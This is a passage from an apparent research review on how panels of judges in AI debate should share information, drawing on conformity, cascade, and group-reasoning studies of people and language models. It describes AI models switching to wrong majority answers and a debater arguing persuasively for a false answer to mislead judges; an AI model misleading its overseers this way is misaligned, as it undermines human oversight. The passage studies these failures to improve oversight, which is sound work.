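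GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20. Instructing one agent to dissent raised their accuracy from 23% to 49%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 89% to 31%. Li and colleagues also compared several ways of running the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have said in each round | 24% | 71% |
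| Each agent gives one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weighs the evidence and votes | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent's first message contains everything it knows | 93% | 98% |

The free-discussion scores are oddly low compared with the 55% that Gemini-2.5-Flash reached on the full set of tasks, so the gains in the table probably overstate what each procedure would add elsewhere. Even so, the models nearly always found the right answer once they had all the facts, unlike the people in the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, who mostly kept to their first choice. For these models, the main obstacle was getting the facts into the discussion.

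Better sharing may therefore help AI panels more than human ones. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI facilitator got human groups to share more information without improving their decisions. But AI judges can also give common knowledge too much weight. In the same paper, the model that made the decision gave more weight to facts labeled as known to more members.

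### What judges of the same transcript do not share

All the judges of a debate read the same transcript, so they share everything the debaters say. Their unshared information is what each judge notices in the transcript or knows from elsewhere. One judge may spot a false step or a question that a debater dodged, and another may know a relevant fact from work.

For example, suppose two AI systems debate whether speed cameras made a town's roads safer. The debater for the cameras says accidents at the camera sites fell from 60 to 40 in a year. The opponent asks whether traffic fell too, and the first debater replies that drivers have slowed down. In fact the cameras made no difference. A new bypass took away a third of the traffic, and accidents fell in proportion.

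Ruth notices that the question about traffic went unanswered. Omar delivers parcels in the town and knows that the bypass opened that year. Ines is aware of neither fact. Ruth's observation is weak evidence by itself, because debaters often ignore questions, and Omar doesn't know whether the bypass took much traffic from those roads. All three choose the cameras, Ruth with confidence 60, Omar with 55 and Ines with 80.

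The false answer wins a majority vote by three to nil and a confidence-weighted vote by 195 to nil. Omar's doubt lowers the weighted total, but the bypass appears in neither result. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a similar case in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. A weighted vote therefore finds the suspect guilty, but the group might not if its members shared all their evidence.

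Discussion could lead the panel to the right verdict if Omar mentions the bypass and Ruth connects it with the dodged question. But Ines may begin by saying that accidents fell by a third, which the others can confirm from the transcript. If Ruth agrees, Omar may decide that the bypass can't be important because nobody else has mentioned it. The panel could then reach the wrong verdict in two minutes, even without pressure to agree.

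This should be less common in a debate than in the experiments. The honest debater wants to win, so has a reason to state the facts that a hidden profile would leave with one member. Judges can also keep the transcript, whereas participants in the experiments by Stasser and Titus and by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had to give up their fact sheets before the discussion. If Ruth points out the dodged question, the others can check the transcript. They can't check Omar's knowledge of the bypass that way, so facts from a judge's own experience are probably the easiest to lose.

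Private observations can also be wrong. Experimenters build hidden profiles so that the unshared facts point to the right answer. But Omar might have misremembered the year, and a panel that trusted him could then overturn a correct verdict. The experiments also don't show how often only one judge in a debate makes the decisive observation. In the hospital debate, Ruth and Omar have both read the figures and need somebody to explain them, which is a different problem from an unshared fact.

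A developer who uses a panel could ask each judge to write down the weakest step on each side, any unanswered questions, and anything relevant they know from elsewhere. The judges would read each other's notes before anyone revealed a preference. One judge could check the arithmetic and another could track unanswered questions. If the judges can still question the debaters, Omar could ask about the bypass directly, and the honest debater could then use the answer.

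This conflicts with asking every judge for an answer before the panel talks, as Carro and colleagues did to measure the effect of discussion. The results of Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that committing to an answer early makes people less willing to change it, even if nobody else sees it. An experimenter could find out how much this affects verdicts by asking only half of the panels for answers before the discussion and comparing the two halves' final verdicts.

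## What conformity experiments show about judges who see each other's answers

A judge who has noticed the decisive fact may still give the wrong answer because the other judges have given it. Psychologists call this conformity. In the 1950s Solomon Asch showed that it occurs even on questions that people almost never get wrong when answering alone.

### Asch's line experiments

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes groups of seven to nine male students who compared the lengths of lines. In each of 18 rounds, they saw a single line and took turns saying aloud which of three others matched it. The two wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. All but one of the students worked for Asch, and in 12 rounds they unanimously gave a wrong answer. The remaining student, who did not know this, spoke next to last.

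The 123 students tested in this position were wrong in 36.8% of those rounds. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong less than 1% of the time. Of the 123 students, 24% never gave in, while 27% went along with the majority in at least 8 of the 12 rounds.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) also reports what happened when Asch varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had almost no effect. Two opponents produced errors 13.6% of the time and three produced them 31.8%, but larger majorities added little. One ally who gave the right answers cut the errors to a quarter of their usual rate. When one person broke with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off, the student's errors still fell to 9%.

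A lone dissenter on a panel of three faces only two opponents, so the pressure to conform may be weaker than on a panel of five. But a dissenter on a larger panel is more likely to have an ally. If one judge in four sees through a misleading argument, a judge who does will have at least one ally 44% of the time on a panel of three and 68% of the time on a panel of five.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Bern, each seated among five confederates. The error rate was 33%, or 25% when people earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The confederates also influenced political opinions, with 72% of people agreeing that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said yes, compared with 29% when they said no. Franzen and Mader also cite an analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%,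 somewhat lower than Asch's.

Paying people for correct answers may not reduce conformity on difficult questions. In an eyewitness experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, payment roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but the result makes sense because people who badly want to be right and can't work out the answer themselves have more reason to copy others. Judges of a difficult debate are often in that position.

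### Fitting in and learning from others

Some of Asch's students said they yielded because they decided that the majority must be right. Others said they did not want to spoil the experiment, or feared that their disagreement revealed some defect in themselves. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes normative influence, the pressure to meet other people's expectations, from informational influence, the use of other people's answers as evidence. The influence on Ines is normative if she says "South" to avoid an argument with Ruth and Omar, and informational if she says it because she thinks two careful readers have probably noticed something.

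To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard gave 101 students Asch's task with three opponents. Some students sat with the opponents and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, while lights showed them the opponents' supposed answers. Some also wrote down their own answer before they learned anyone else's. Each student could make up to 24 errors in the direction of the majority.

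| What the student did before seeing the others' answers | Average errors, face to face | Average errors, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Wrote an answer on a pad and erased it after each round | Not tested | 3.9 |
| Wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Wrote an answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Anonymity reduced the errors only a little, although some students had not realised that their answers were anonymous, so the true effect may be larger. Deutsch and Gerard attribute at least some of the remaining errors to informational influence. Writing an answer first reduced errors far more. Even writing it on an erasable pad that nobody else would read cut them by a third.

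Deutsch and Gerard told another set of anonymous students that they formed a group and the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students wrote nothing beforehand and made 12.5 errors on average, more than twice as many as anonymous students without a group prize. Almost half of them mentioned feeling obliged to the other members. Paying a panel for its joint accuracy might therefore increase conformity, so paying each judge separately seems safer.

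Writing an answer down first probably helps real judges less than it helped Deutsch and Gerard's subjects. Deutsch and Gerard counted only rounds in which the majority was wrong, so anyone who kept their first answer looked accurate. On a real panel the majority is often right, and a judge who has written down a wrong answer may then reject a good correction, as in the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues.

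### Information cascades

Following the others can be the best choice for each judge and still make the panel less accurate. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people disregard their own information because the answers they have already heard are stronger evidence.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines read a debate between two answers, North and South, which are equally likely beforehand. Each forms an impression that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. They then announce their answers in turn, without giving reasons.

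1. Ruth has nothing else to go on, follows the impression and says "South".
2. Omar's impression also favours South, so he says "South". Had it favoured North, the two impressions would have cancelled out, and he would have gone with his own.
3. Ines's impression favours North. But she can infer the impressions of Ruth and Omar from their answers, so she has two impressions for South and one for North. The odds in favour of South are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7), or 7 to 3. She does best to say "South".
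4. A fourth judge learns nothing from Ines, who would have said "South" whatever her impression was. The fourth judge therefore faces the same choice as Ines, and so does everyone after that.

With three judges, the cascade makes the verdict look unanimous but doesn't change it, because two matching votes are already a majority. It does change the verdicts of larger panels. The table uses the invented debates from earlier, in which a judge's own impression is right 70% of the time, or 35% if the debate is misleading. The judges cannot tell which kind they are reading.

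| Judges | Ordinary debates, separate votes | Ordinary debates, votes in turn | Misleading debates, separate votes | Misleading debates, votes in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 84.0% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 84.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% |

When judges vote in turn on ordinary debates, most of the extra judges add little accuracy. Voting in turn does help on misleading debates, but only because most members' own opinions don't affect the result, and a large majority of members would have been fooled. Five judges who vote separately are right in 83.7% of ordinary debates and 23.5% of misleading ones, which is about as accurate as nine who vote in turn, and they cost less.

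Voting in turn also makes agreement misleading. If nine judges vote separately in an ordinary debate and all agree, they are almost certainly right. If they vote in turn, a unanimous answer is right 84.5% of the time, because only the first two answers contain any evidence.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) produced such cascades in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They secretly chose one of two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen urn, then publicly guessed which urn it was and earned a small payment if right. A single ball pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where earlier guesses made one possible, and some led to the wrong urn.

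Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the effect and also observed substantial cascades when people had an incentive to match others' reports. Khan and colleagues selected judges by their agreement with the consensus. Their judges worked separately, but selecting judges this way would reward copying if they could see each other's answers.

A cascade can correct itself if enough people keep acting on their own judgement. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a reanalysis of an online music experiment in which a song's popularity came to match its appeal more closely as listeners made more choices. A panel of three or even twelve judges makes few choices, so it has little chance to correct itself this way. It is easier to have everyone vote at once, or to ask judges for their reasons. If Ines explains why she leaned towards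 North, the others get evidence that her vote alone wouldn't give them.

### The dispute over shared estimates

Experiments on numerical estimates have produced conflicting results about whether social influence makes a group less accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Switzerland factual questions about the country, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some learned nothing, some saw the average of their group of twelve, and some saw every member's estimate. When students saw the average or the individual estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

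Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) replied in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They placed people in online networks of 40 and showed each person the average estimate of the people they were connected to. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. When one person was connected to everybody else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this made it more accurate.

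A small example shows how both results are possible. The true number is 100, and three people estimate 90, 110 and 160, so their average is 120.

| How they revise | New estimates | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 105, 115, 140 | 120 |
| Only the least accurate person moves halfway to the average | 90, 110, 140 | 113 |
| The others move halfway to the person who said 160 | 125, 135, 160 | 140 |

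If everyone revises their estimates equally toward the others', the estimates converge without improving, as in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. The average improves if people with worse estimates revise them more, and Becker and colleagues found that they did. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) reports the same improvement on politically charged questions of fact, even when everyone in a network belonged to one party. But equal influence does not guarantee an improvement, because the groups in the Lorenz experiment had no central member either and did not improve.

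A debate verdict has no average to improve, but the same condition applies. Contact between judges helps if those who are wrong give way more readily than those who are right. That would probably happen in the hospital debate, because Ines, who is right, is far surer than Ruth and Omar. In the debate about speed cameras, however, the surest judge had missed both the dodged question and the bypass. A persuasive but wrong argument is likely to produce confident judges of that sort. The results of Becker and colleagues are therefore least reassuring about such arguments, which are the ones a developer most needs judges to resist.

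### Conformity in AI models

AI models also change their answers to match those of others, but to very different degrees. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first.

The model conformed to a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when the majority was labelled as fellow AI assistants, and 11.8% when it was labelled as human. The rate was 19.6% when the majority was labelled "safety-aligned" and 6.2% when it was labelled as not safety-aligned. Adding a correct ally from the same group as the majority made no difference, whereas in Asch's experiments an ally reduced conformity. When the majority shared the model's label and the ally did not, conformity rose to 21.4%. An AI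 panel therefore can't count on one dissenter to stop the others from conforming.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared good and bad answer changes in four small models, now a few generations old. Each model answered a question, saw six peers' answers without reasons, and answered again.

| Peers' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
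|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | Not measured |
| All right | Not measured | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but the comparison is not quite even. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already had the most support, so making all the peers wrong was a bigger change than making them all right. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably also harder. Results varied widely between models. A unanimous wrong group changed 95.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers but only 18.4% of Gemma-2-9B's.

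Recent frontier models conform as well. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fill a gap in a sentence a hundred times. They then offered each model its favourite word and an alternative, and told it that up to ten participants had chosen the alternative. With ten participants, models chose the alternative 49 percentage points more often if it was a word they sometimes chose on their own, but no more often if it had a quite different meaning. Five participants had nearly as much effect as ten.

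These shifts are not errors, because several words can fit the same sentence. But they suggest that a model shifts most toward a group's answer when that answer is already plausible to the model. Debaters try to make their answers plausible, so a well-argued false answer may spread through an AI panel much more easily than an absurd one.

Following the others is sometimes reasonable for a model, as it is for Ines. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapts the cascade experiment to AI models. In one version, a model acting as a lawyer gets a clue and sees the verdicts of up to three experts. The clue and each expert are right 55% of the time. If the experts err independently, two who agree are better evidence than the clue.

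In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on matters without a right answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple, so peers' votes could not help a model find one. Four of six models followed their peers more often when the prompt described the ballot as named instead of anonymous. Five did so more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect their evaluation. Anonymous voting may therefore be worth using on AI panels too, and it requires only a change to the prompt.

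### Private answers, anonymous reasons and a record of changes

The Delphi method avoids much of this pressure while still letting people learn from each other. Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others developed it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, starting in the 1950s, to collect forecasts from experts. Each expert answers alone. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts answer again, for a few rounds or until the answers settle. Irving and Askell listed the method among their options for teams of judges, and a debate panel could use it with few changes.

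Each judge would first write down a verdict and a confidence, along with notes on the weak steps in the debate. The organiser would circulate only the notes. The judges would then answer again in private and say what, if anything, had changed their minds. For the hospital debate, the organiser's record might look like this:

| Judge | First answer | Final answer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
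| Ruth | South, 40 | North, 80 | "I compared the totals and forgot who the patients were" |
| Omar | South, 45 | North, 55 | "The notes mostly seem to favour North" |
| Ines | North, 95 | North, 95 | None |

The final vote is unanimous, but Omar has only followed the others. A developer who counted his first answer would get a two-to-one majority for North, which reflects the evidence more fairly. If judges on a panel changed their answers only for reasons like Omar's, the first vote would be safer to use.

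Anonymity can hide who knows what. Omar's remark about the bypass deserves more weight if it comes from somebody who drives past it every day. The organiser can let judges say how they know something without giving their names.

To make judges less likely to stick to their first answers, a developer can describe those answers as provisional and hide them from the other judges. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people held less firmly to an answer that they had erased and that nobody else would read.

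The developer also can't rely on the judges' stated reasons. All the students who yielded in Asch's experiments underestimated how often they had gone along with the majority, and Soffer and colleagues cite evidence that AI models' written reasoning often omits the social cues that influenced them. Changes in the judges' verdicts are better evidence. On debates with known answers, a developer could show half of the panels only the notes and the other half both the notes and the verdicts, then count how many judges in each half switch from the true answer to the false one.

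## Experiments in which discussion improved the group's answer

In most of the conformity experiments, people saw each other's answers but not the reasons for them. On some problems, groups that can exchange reasons do far better than their members do alone. The best-known example is a four-card puzzle.

### The four-card problem

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the puzzle, known as the selection task, in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The proposed rule is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must choose only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

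Most people choose A and 4, or A alone. The right answer is A and 7.

| Card | What the hidden side could reveal | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An odd number would break the rule | Yes |
| K | Nothing, because the rule does not mention consonants | No |
| 4 | Nothing, because both a vowel and a consonant are allowed | No |
| 7 | A vowel would break the rule | Yes |

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students this task in 1998. According to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, 9% of the students working alone found the right cards, compared with 70% of those who discussed the task in groups. Two later studies found smaller but still large differences, with 9% succeeding alone and 50% in groups in one study, and 20% and 63% in the other. Most people, including experts on the psychology of reasoning, underestimate this benefit.

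A majority vote could not have produced these results. If five people each have an independent 9% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right less than 1% of the time. Even a "truth wins" scheme, in which one right member is enough, does not fully explain the results, because only 43% of random groups of six would include someone who could solve the puzzle alone. Some groups therefore probably worked together to find an answer that no member had at the start.

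### Answers that one person can demonstrate

"Truth wins" describes problems whose answers people can demonstrate to each other. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) defined these as problems with "a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical conceptual system", such as logic or arithmetic. Matters of judgement, such as which of two paintings is better, are at the other extreme. Laughlin and Ellis also required that those who are wrong know enough to recognise a correct solution when they hear one, and that the person who is right have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. The card puzzle easily meets these conditions, because once somebody says "What if there's an A behind the 7?", the others can check the point for themselves.

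People might still be following whoever sounds surest. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested this with another puzzle. Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who is not married. Does a married person look at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul is a married person looking at her.

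In one experiment, people answered a puzzle alone and then read a short argument against their answer. Earlier participants had written the arguments, which contained no signs of confidence. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had answered correctly switched to the wrong one. People who were very sure of their wrong answer changed it about as often as those who were less sure.

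A variation came closer to a debate, because everyone read one argument for each answer. Of 50 people who started out wrong, 21 switched to the right answer, and again nobody switched the other way. Trouche and colleagues then altered the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" was correct, but kept the argument for "yes". Only 1 person in 26 accepted it, so the argument's logic, not its wording, must have persuaded people in the original version.

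These results are encouraging for AI debate, but they probably overstate how well discussion would work there. Nobody who had solved the puzzle switched to the wrong answer, presumably because they had already rejected the argument for it, which is the one that occurs to most people first. A trained debater could use an argument that the judge has never heard.

Discussion had a stronger effect than a written argument. In a third experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share who answered correctly rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one member had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 groups chose the right answer. In five of them, a single member had to persuade everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups found the answer even though no member had solved the puzzle alone. Trouche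 and colleagues excluded one group in which a member had solved the puzzle but the group decided that "married" and "not married" might not cover widowers.

Students also worked alone afterwards on two new puzzles, one of which really had no definite answer. 39% got both right, which suggests that many had understood the reasoning and were not just giving in. This matters for a panel because jurors sometimes join a verdict they privately reject.

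Judges who are still wrong at the end of an AI debate have already read an argument for the right answer. Discussion could help them because another judge can find out what they misunderstood and address it. The transcript addresses that misunderstanding only if the debaters happened to raise it.

### When the right answer is hard to explain

Trouche and colleagues found a less favourable case when they gave arithmetic problems to 151 French schoolchildren, most of them aged ten or eleven. In one problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10 because they think the collector loses €10 by paying €80 for a stamp that had just sold for €70.

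On two other problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which somebody had the right answer adopted it. On the stamp problem, only 8 of 13 did, and more confident members often persuaded the others of a wrong answer. The children who were right had usually just added up the payments. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children could show how they had got €20 but could not explain what was wrong with the reasoning that led to €10. In an earlier study with university students, the share who gave the usual wrong answer dropped from 46% to 12% when the collector traded two different objects instead of the same one twice.

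Confidence can also mislead adults on problems with demonstrable answers. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose surer member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose surer member was wrong. In another study, the only person with the right answer often kept quiet if unsure of it.

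Being able to argue about a problem helps a group more than seeing the right answer. In Claidière, Trouche and Mercier's *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, the correct solution to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### Following the surer person

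On some questions, people can share only how sure they are. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied pairs who had to detect a faint visual signal in *Optimally Interacting Minds*. In the task, as described in *Joint perceptual decision-making*, two people each saw two 85-millisecond displays of six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display contained that patch, and if they disagreed, they talked until they agreed.

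Two people who were nearly equally good at a visual task did better together than the better of them did alone, even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. But when one was much better at the task than the other, the pair did worse than its better member.

Bahrami and colleagues explain both results with a model in which each person reports how strong the signal seemed compared with their own uncertainty, and the pair adds the two reports. If the members have sensitivities s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is:

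s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The model predicts that two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 will reach 1.41 together, while a pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 will reach only 0.92. It also predicts that a pair will beat its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than about 41% of the better member's. Below that, the weaker member's reports add more noise than information, because the pair gives both members' reports equal weight.

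Talking may not be necessary to get this benefit. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested people separately, then paired them on paper and took the more confident member's answer. He first put their confidence ratings on a common scale, since some people always sound more confident than others. He also included comparisons of lines and shapes that most people got wrong.

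| Questions | More accurate member | Surer answer | Less sure answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patches | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Length of lines, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Length of lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Area of shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Area of shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Taking the more confident person's answer helped when most people were right, but when most were wrong it did harm, and following the less confident person worked better. For example, Koriat's earlier results suggest that when two people disagree about whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

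Koriat's explanation is that people answer by thinking of a few considerations from a stock they largely share, and feel sure when these all point the same way. Suppose 70% of the considerations favour the wrong answer and each judge thinks of five at random. All five favour the wrong answer with probability 0.7⁵ = 16.8%, and all five favour the right one with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.2%. About 99% of the judges who feel completely sure are therefore wrong, compared with 70% of those whose considerations split three to two. If 70% of the considerations favoured the right answer instead, about 99% of the completely sure judges would be right.

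A debater can make many small points for a false answer. The judges who remember the most of them would be both confident and wrong, and a confidence-weighted vote would favour them. Weighting would have corrected the hospital verdict because Ines, who was right, was also the most confident. Koriat's results suggest that it is unusual for the most confident judge to be right when most judges are wrong.

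The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, commenting on Koriat's work in a British Psychological Society article, asked whether people can tell in advance which problems will mislead a crowd. Without a way to tell, a developer cannot know when to trust the most confident judge.

### Pooling the answers of several small groups

The most striking evidence for discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). At a 2015 event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 audience members answered eight numerical questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight questions alone again.

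Navajas and colleagues had complete answers from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers. A second chance to think does not explain the improvement, because on questions that people had not discussed, averages of their second answers had at most 3% less error than averages of their first.

However, one group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten people's. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Discussion had made answers more alike within each group but less alike across groups, so averaging across groups could cancel more of their errors. Pooling second answers from people in different groups gave 26% less error than pooling the same number from people who had talked to each other.

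The psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that a minute is very short for five people to discuss anything, and that the live setting shows little about what the groups did. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. They rated this 7.7 out of 10 on average, against a little over 6 for following whoever sounded most confident.

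In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 125 groups of four in text chats. This time, even single groups were more accurate than the average of their members' first answers. Some of the researchers also worked on the earlier experiment, but the new paper cites three other replications as well.

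In the chats, some groups combined the numbers that members had brought with them, while others broke the question into parts. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues illustrate the second method with an imaginary group that compares the Eiffel Tower to a building of 100 storeys at 3.5 metres each, which gives 350 metres, only 26 too many. Groups that worked in parts tended to make smaller errors. The correlation was weak, at −0.20, but a further experiment supports the link, because groups told to break questions into parts did better than groups told to combine their first estimates. A debate panel could similarly check the steps of an argument one at a time before anyone proposes a verdict.

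### Several panels for one debate

The results from Buenos Aires suggest a design between an independent vote and one large panel. A developer could split nine judges into three panels of three, with no contact between panels. Each panel would discuss the debate and return a verdict, and the majority of the three verdicts would decide the outcome. AISI cites the Buenos Aires experiment in its research agenda when it asks whether raters should discuss before they rate.

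The benefit may not fully carry over to AI debates, because estimates that are too high can offset ones that are too low, whereas a debate verdict is either right or wrong. When several panels' verdicts are pooled, each panel acts as one judge in Condorcet's theorem, so pooling helps only on debates where each panel is usually right.

In the invented misleading debates, the panel's answer depends heavily on the quality of its discussion. Each judge has a 35% chance of seeing the flaw in the false argument. Suppose that two judges who see it always persuade the third, while a lone judge who sees it only sometimes persuades the other two.

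| How often a lone judge who sees the flaw persuades the other two | One panel of three is right | The majority of three panels is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| One time in four | 39.3% | 34.1% |
| Half the time | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Four times in five | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| Always | 72.5% | 81.5% |

Nine judges who vote separately are right in 17.2% of these debates, so even mediocre discussions do better than the vote. But pooling panels is better than using one panel only if a lone judge can persuade the others at least about half the time. The students who solved the puzzle about Linda persuaded their groups well over half the time, while most lone dissenters on juries fail to persuade the other jurors.

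If a lone judge who saw the flaw could always persuade the others, one panel of nine would do even better, reaching the right answer 97.9% of the time, because it would nearly always include such a judge. In practice that judge might face eight opponents, and one persuasive mistake could mislead the whole panel. With three separate panels, a mistake that starts in one discussion cannot spread to the others. Agreement between panels is also better evidence than agreement within a panel, whose members may have followed each other. But separate panels do not help if they all start with the same misreading.

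If reading and discussion each take ten minutes, three panels of three people need 180 person-minutes, twice as many as nine people who read and vote separately.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, combined discussion with statistical pooling of many forecasts in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, either alone or in online teams that shared information and reasons. Mellers and others (2014) reported in *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament* that working in teams improved accuracy, as did training in probability and putting the best 2% of forecasters into elite teams. However, forecasters could pass on news they found to their team, so some of the teams' advantage may have come from sharing facts that some members lacked. Judges who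 all read the same transcript have fewer such facts to share.

### Flaws that a judge can show to the others

In the hospital debate, Ines can demonstrate the flaw by starting from the totals. South treated 100 gravely ill patients and 900 others. At North's survival rates, 90 of the gravely ill patients and 891 of the others would have lived, a total of 981, compared with the 953 whom South actually saved. Ruth and Omar can check this with the figures in the transcript. This would be a better demonstration than pointing out that North had higher survival rates for both kinds of patient, because Ruth and Omar might accept that and still feel that the totals matter more, like the children who could not give up the €10 loss.

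Sometimes a flaw is a matter of impression. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a well-known novelist wrote an unsigned letter. The novelist did not write it, but the debater who claims the novelist did quotes several passages from it that resemble the novels. Ruth has read all the novels and thinks the letter sounds wrong, though she can't say why. Omar and Ines find the resemblance convincing. Ruth can only tell them how sure she is, and they can't check whether her impression is reliable. The panel is in much the same position as Koriat's pairs.

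A good question could turn some impressions into evidence that others can check. For example, Ruth could ask the honest debater to list words in the letter that appear nowhere in the novels. Discussion might also help a little without such evidence. *Thinking together* (2026) cites earlier work in which talking in groups made people better at detecting lies, a task that often depends on impressions.

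The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion improves performance when group members share incentives but disagree. Judges on a panel share an incentive if the developer rewards accuracy, but they may not disagree if they have all made the same mistake.

### Judges who share a misreading

Discussion usually failed to produce the right answer when nobody in the group had started with it. This happened in 8 of 11 such groups in the study of Swiss students and in 28 of 37 among the French schoolchildren. These results partly support the objection that discussion will reinforce a misreading the judges share. The groups had no right answers to lose, but discussion could still have made their members more confident. Moshman, whose experiment with Geil produced the most impressive result, also accepts that groups can be less rational than their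 members.

Discussion can do more harm when the right answer depends on an idea the group has not learned. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Iris Levin and Sidney Druyan in which schoolchildren gave more wrong answers to a physics problem after discussing it. To solve it, they had to distinguish ordinary speed from the speed of rotation, which they had probably never been taught to do. The wrong answer fitted what they knew better than the right one did, so sensible arguments persuaded them to accept it.

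Developers want to use AI debate for questions that judges do not fully understand, so panels could often be in the same position as these children. The honest debater has a chance to teach the judges the missing idea, which nobody in the children's groups could do. But the judges must learn it well enough to recognise a correct argument, and the opposing debater will try to confuse them.

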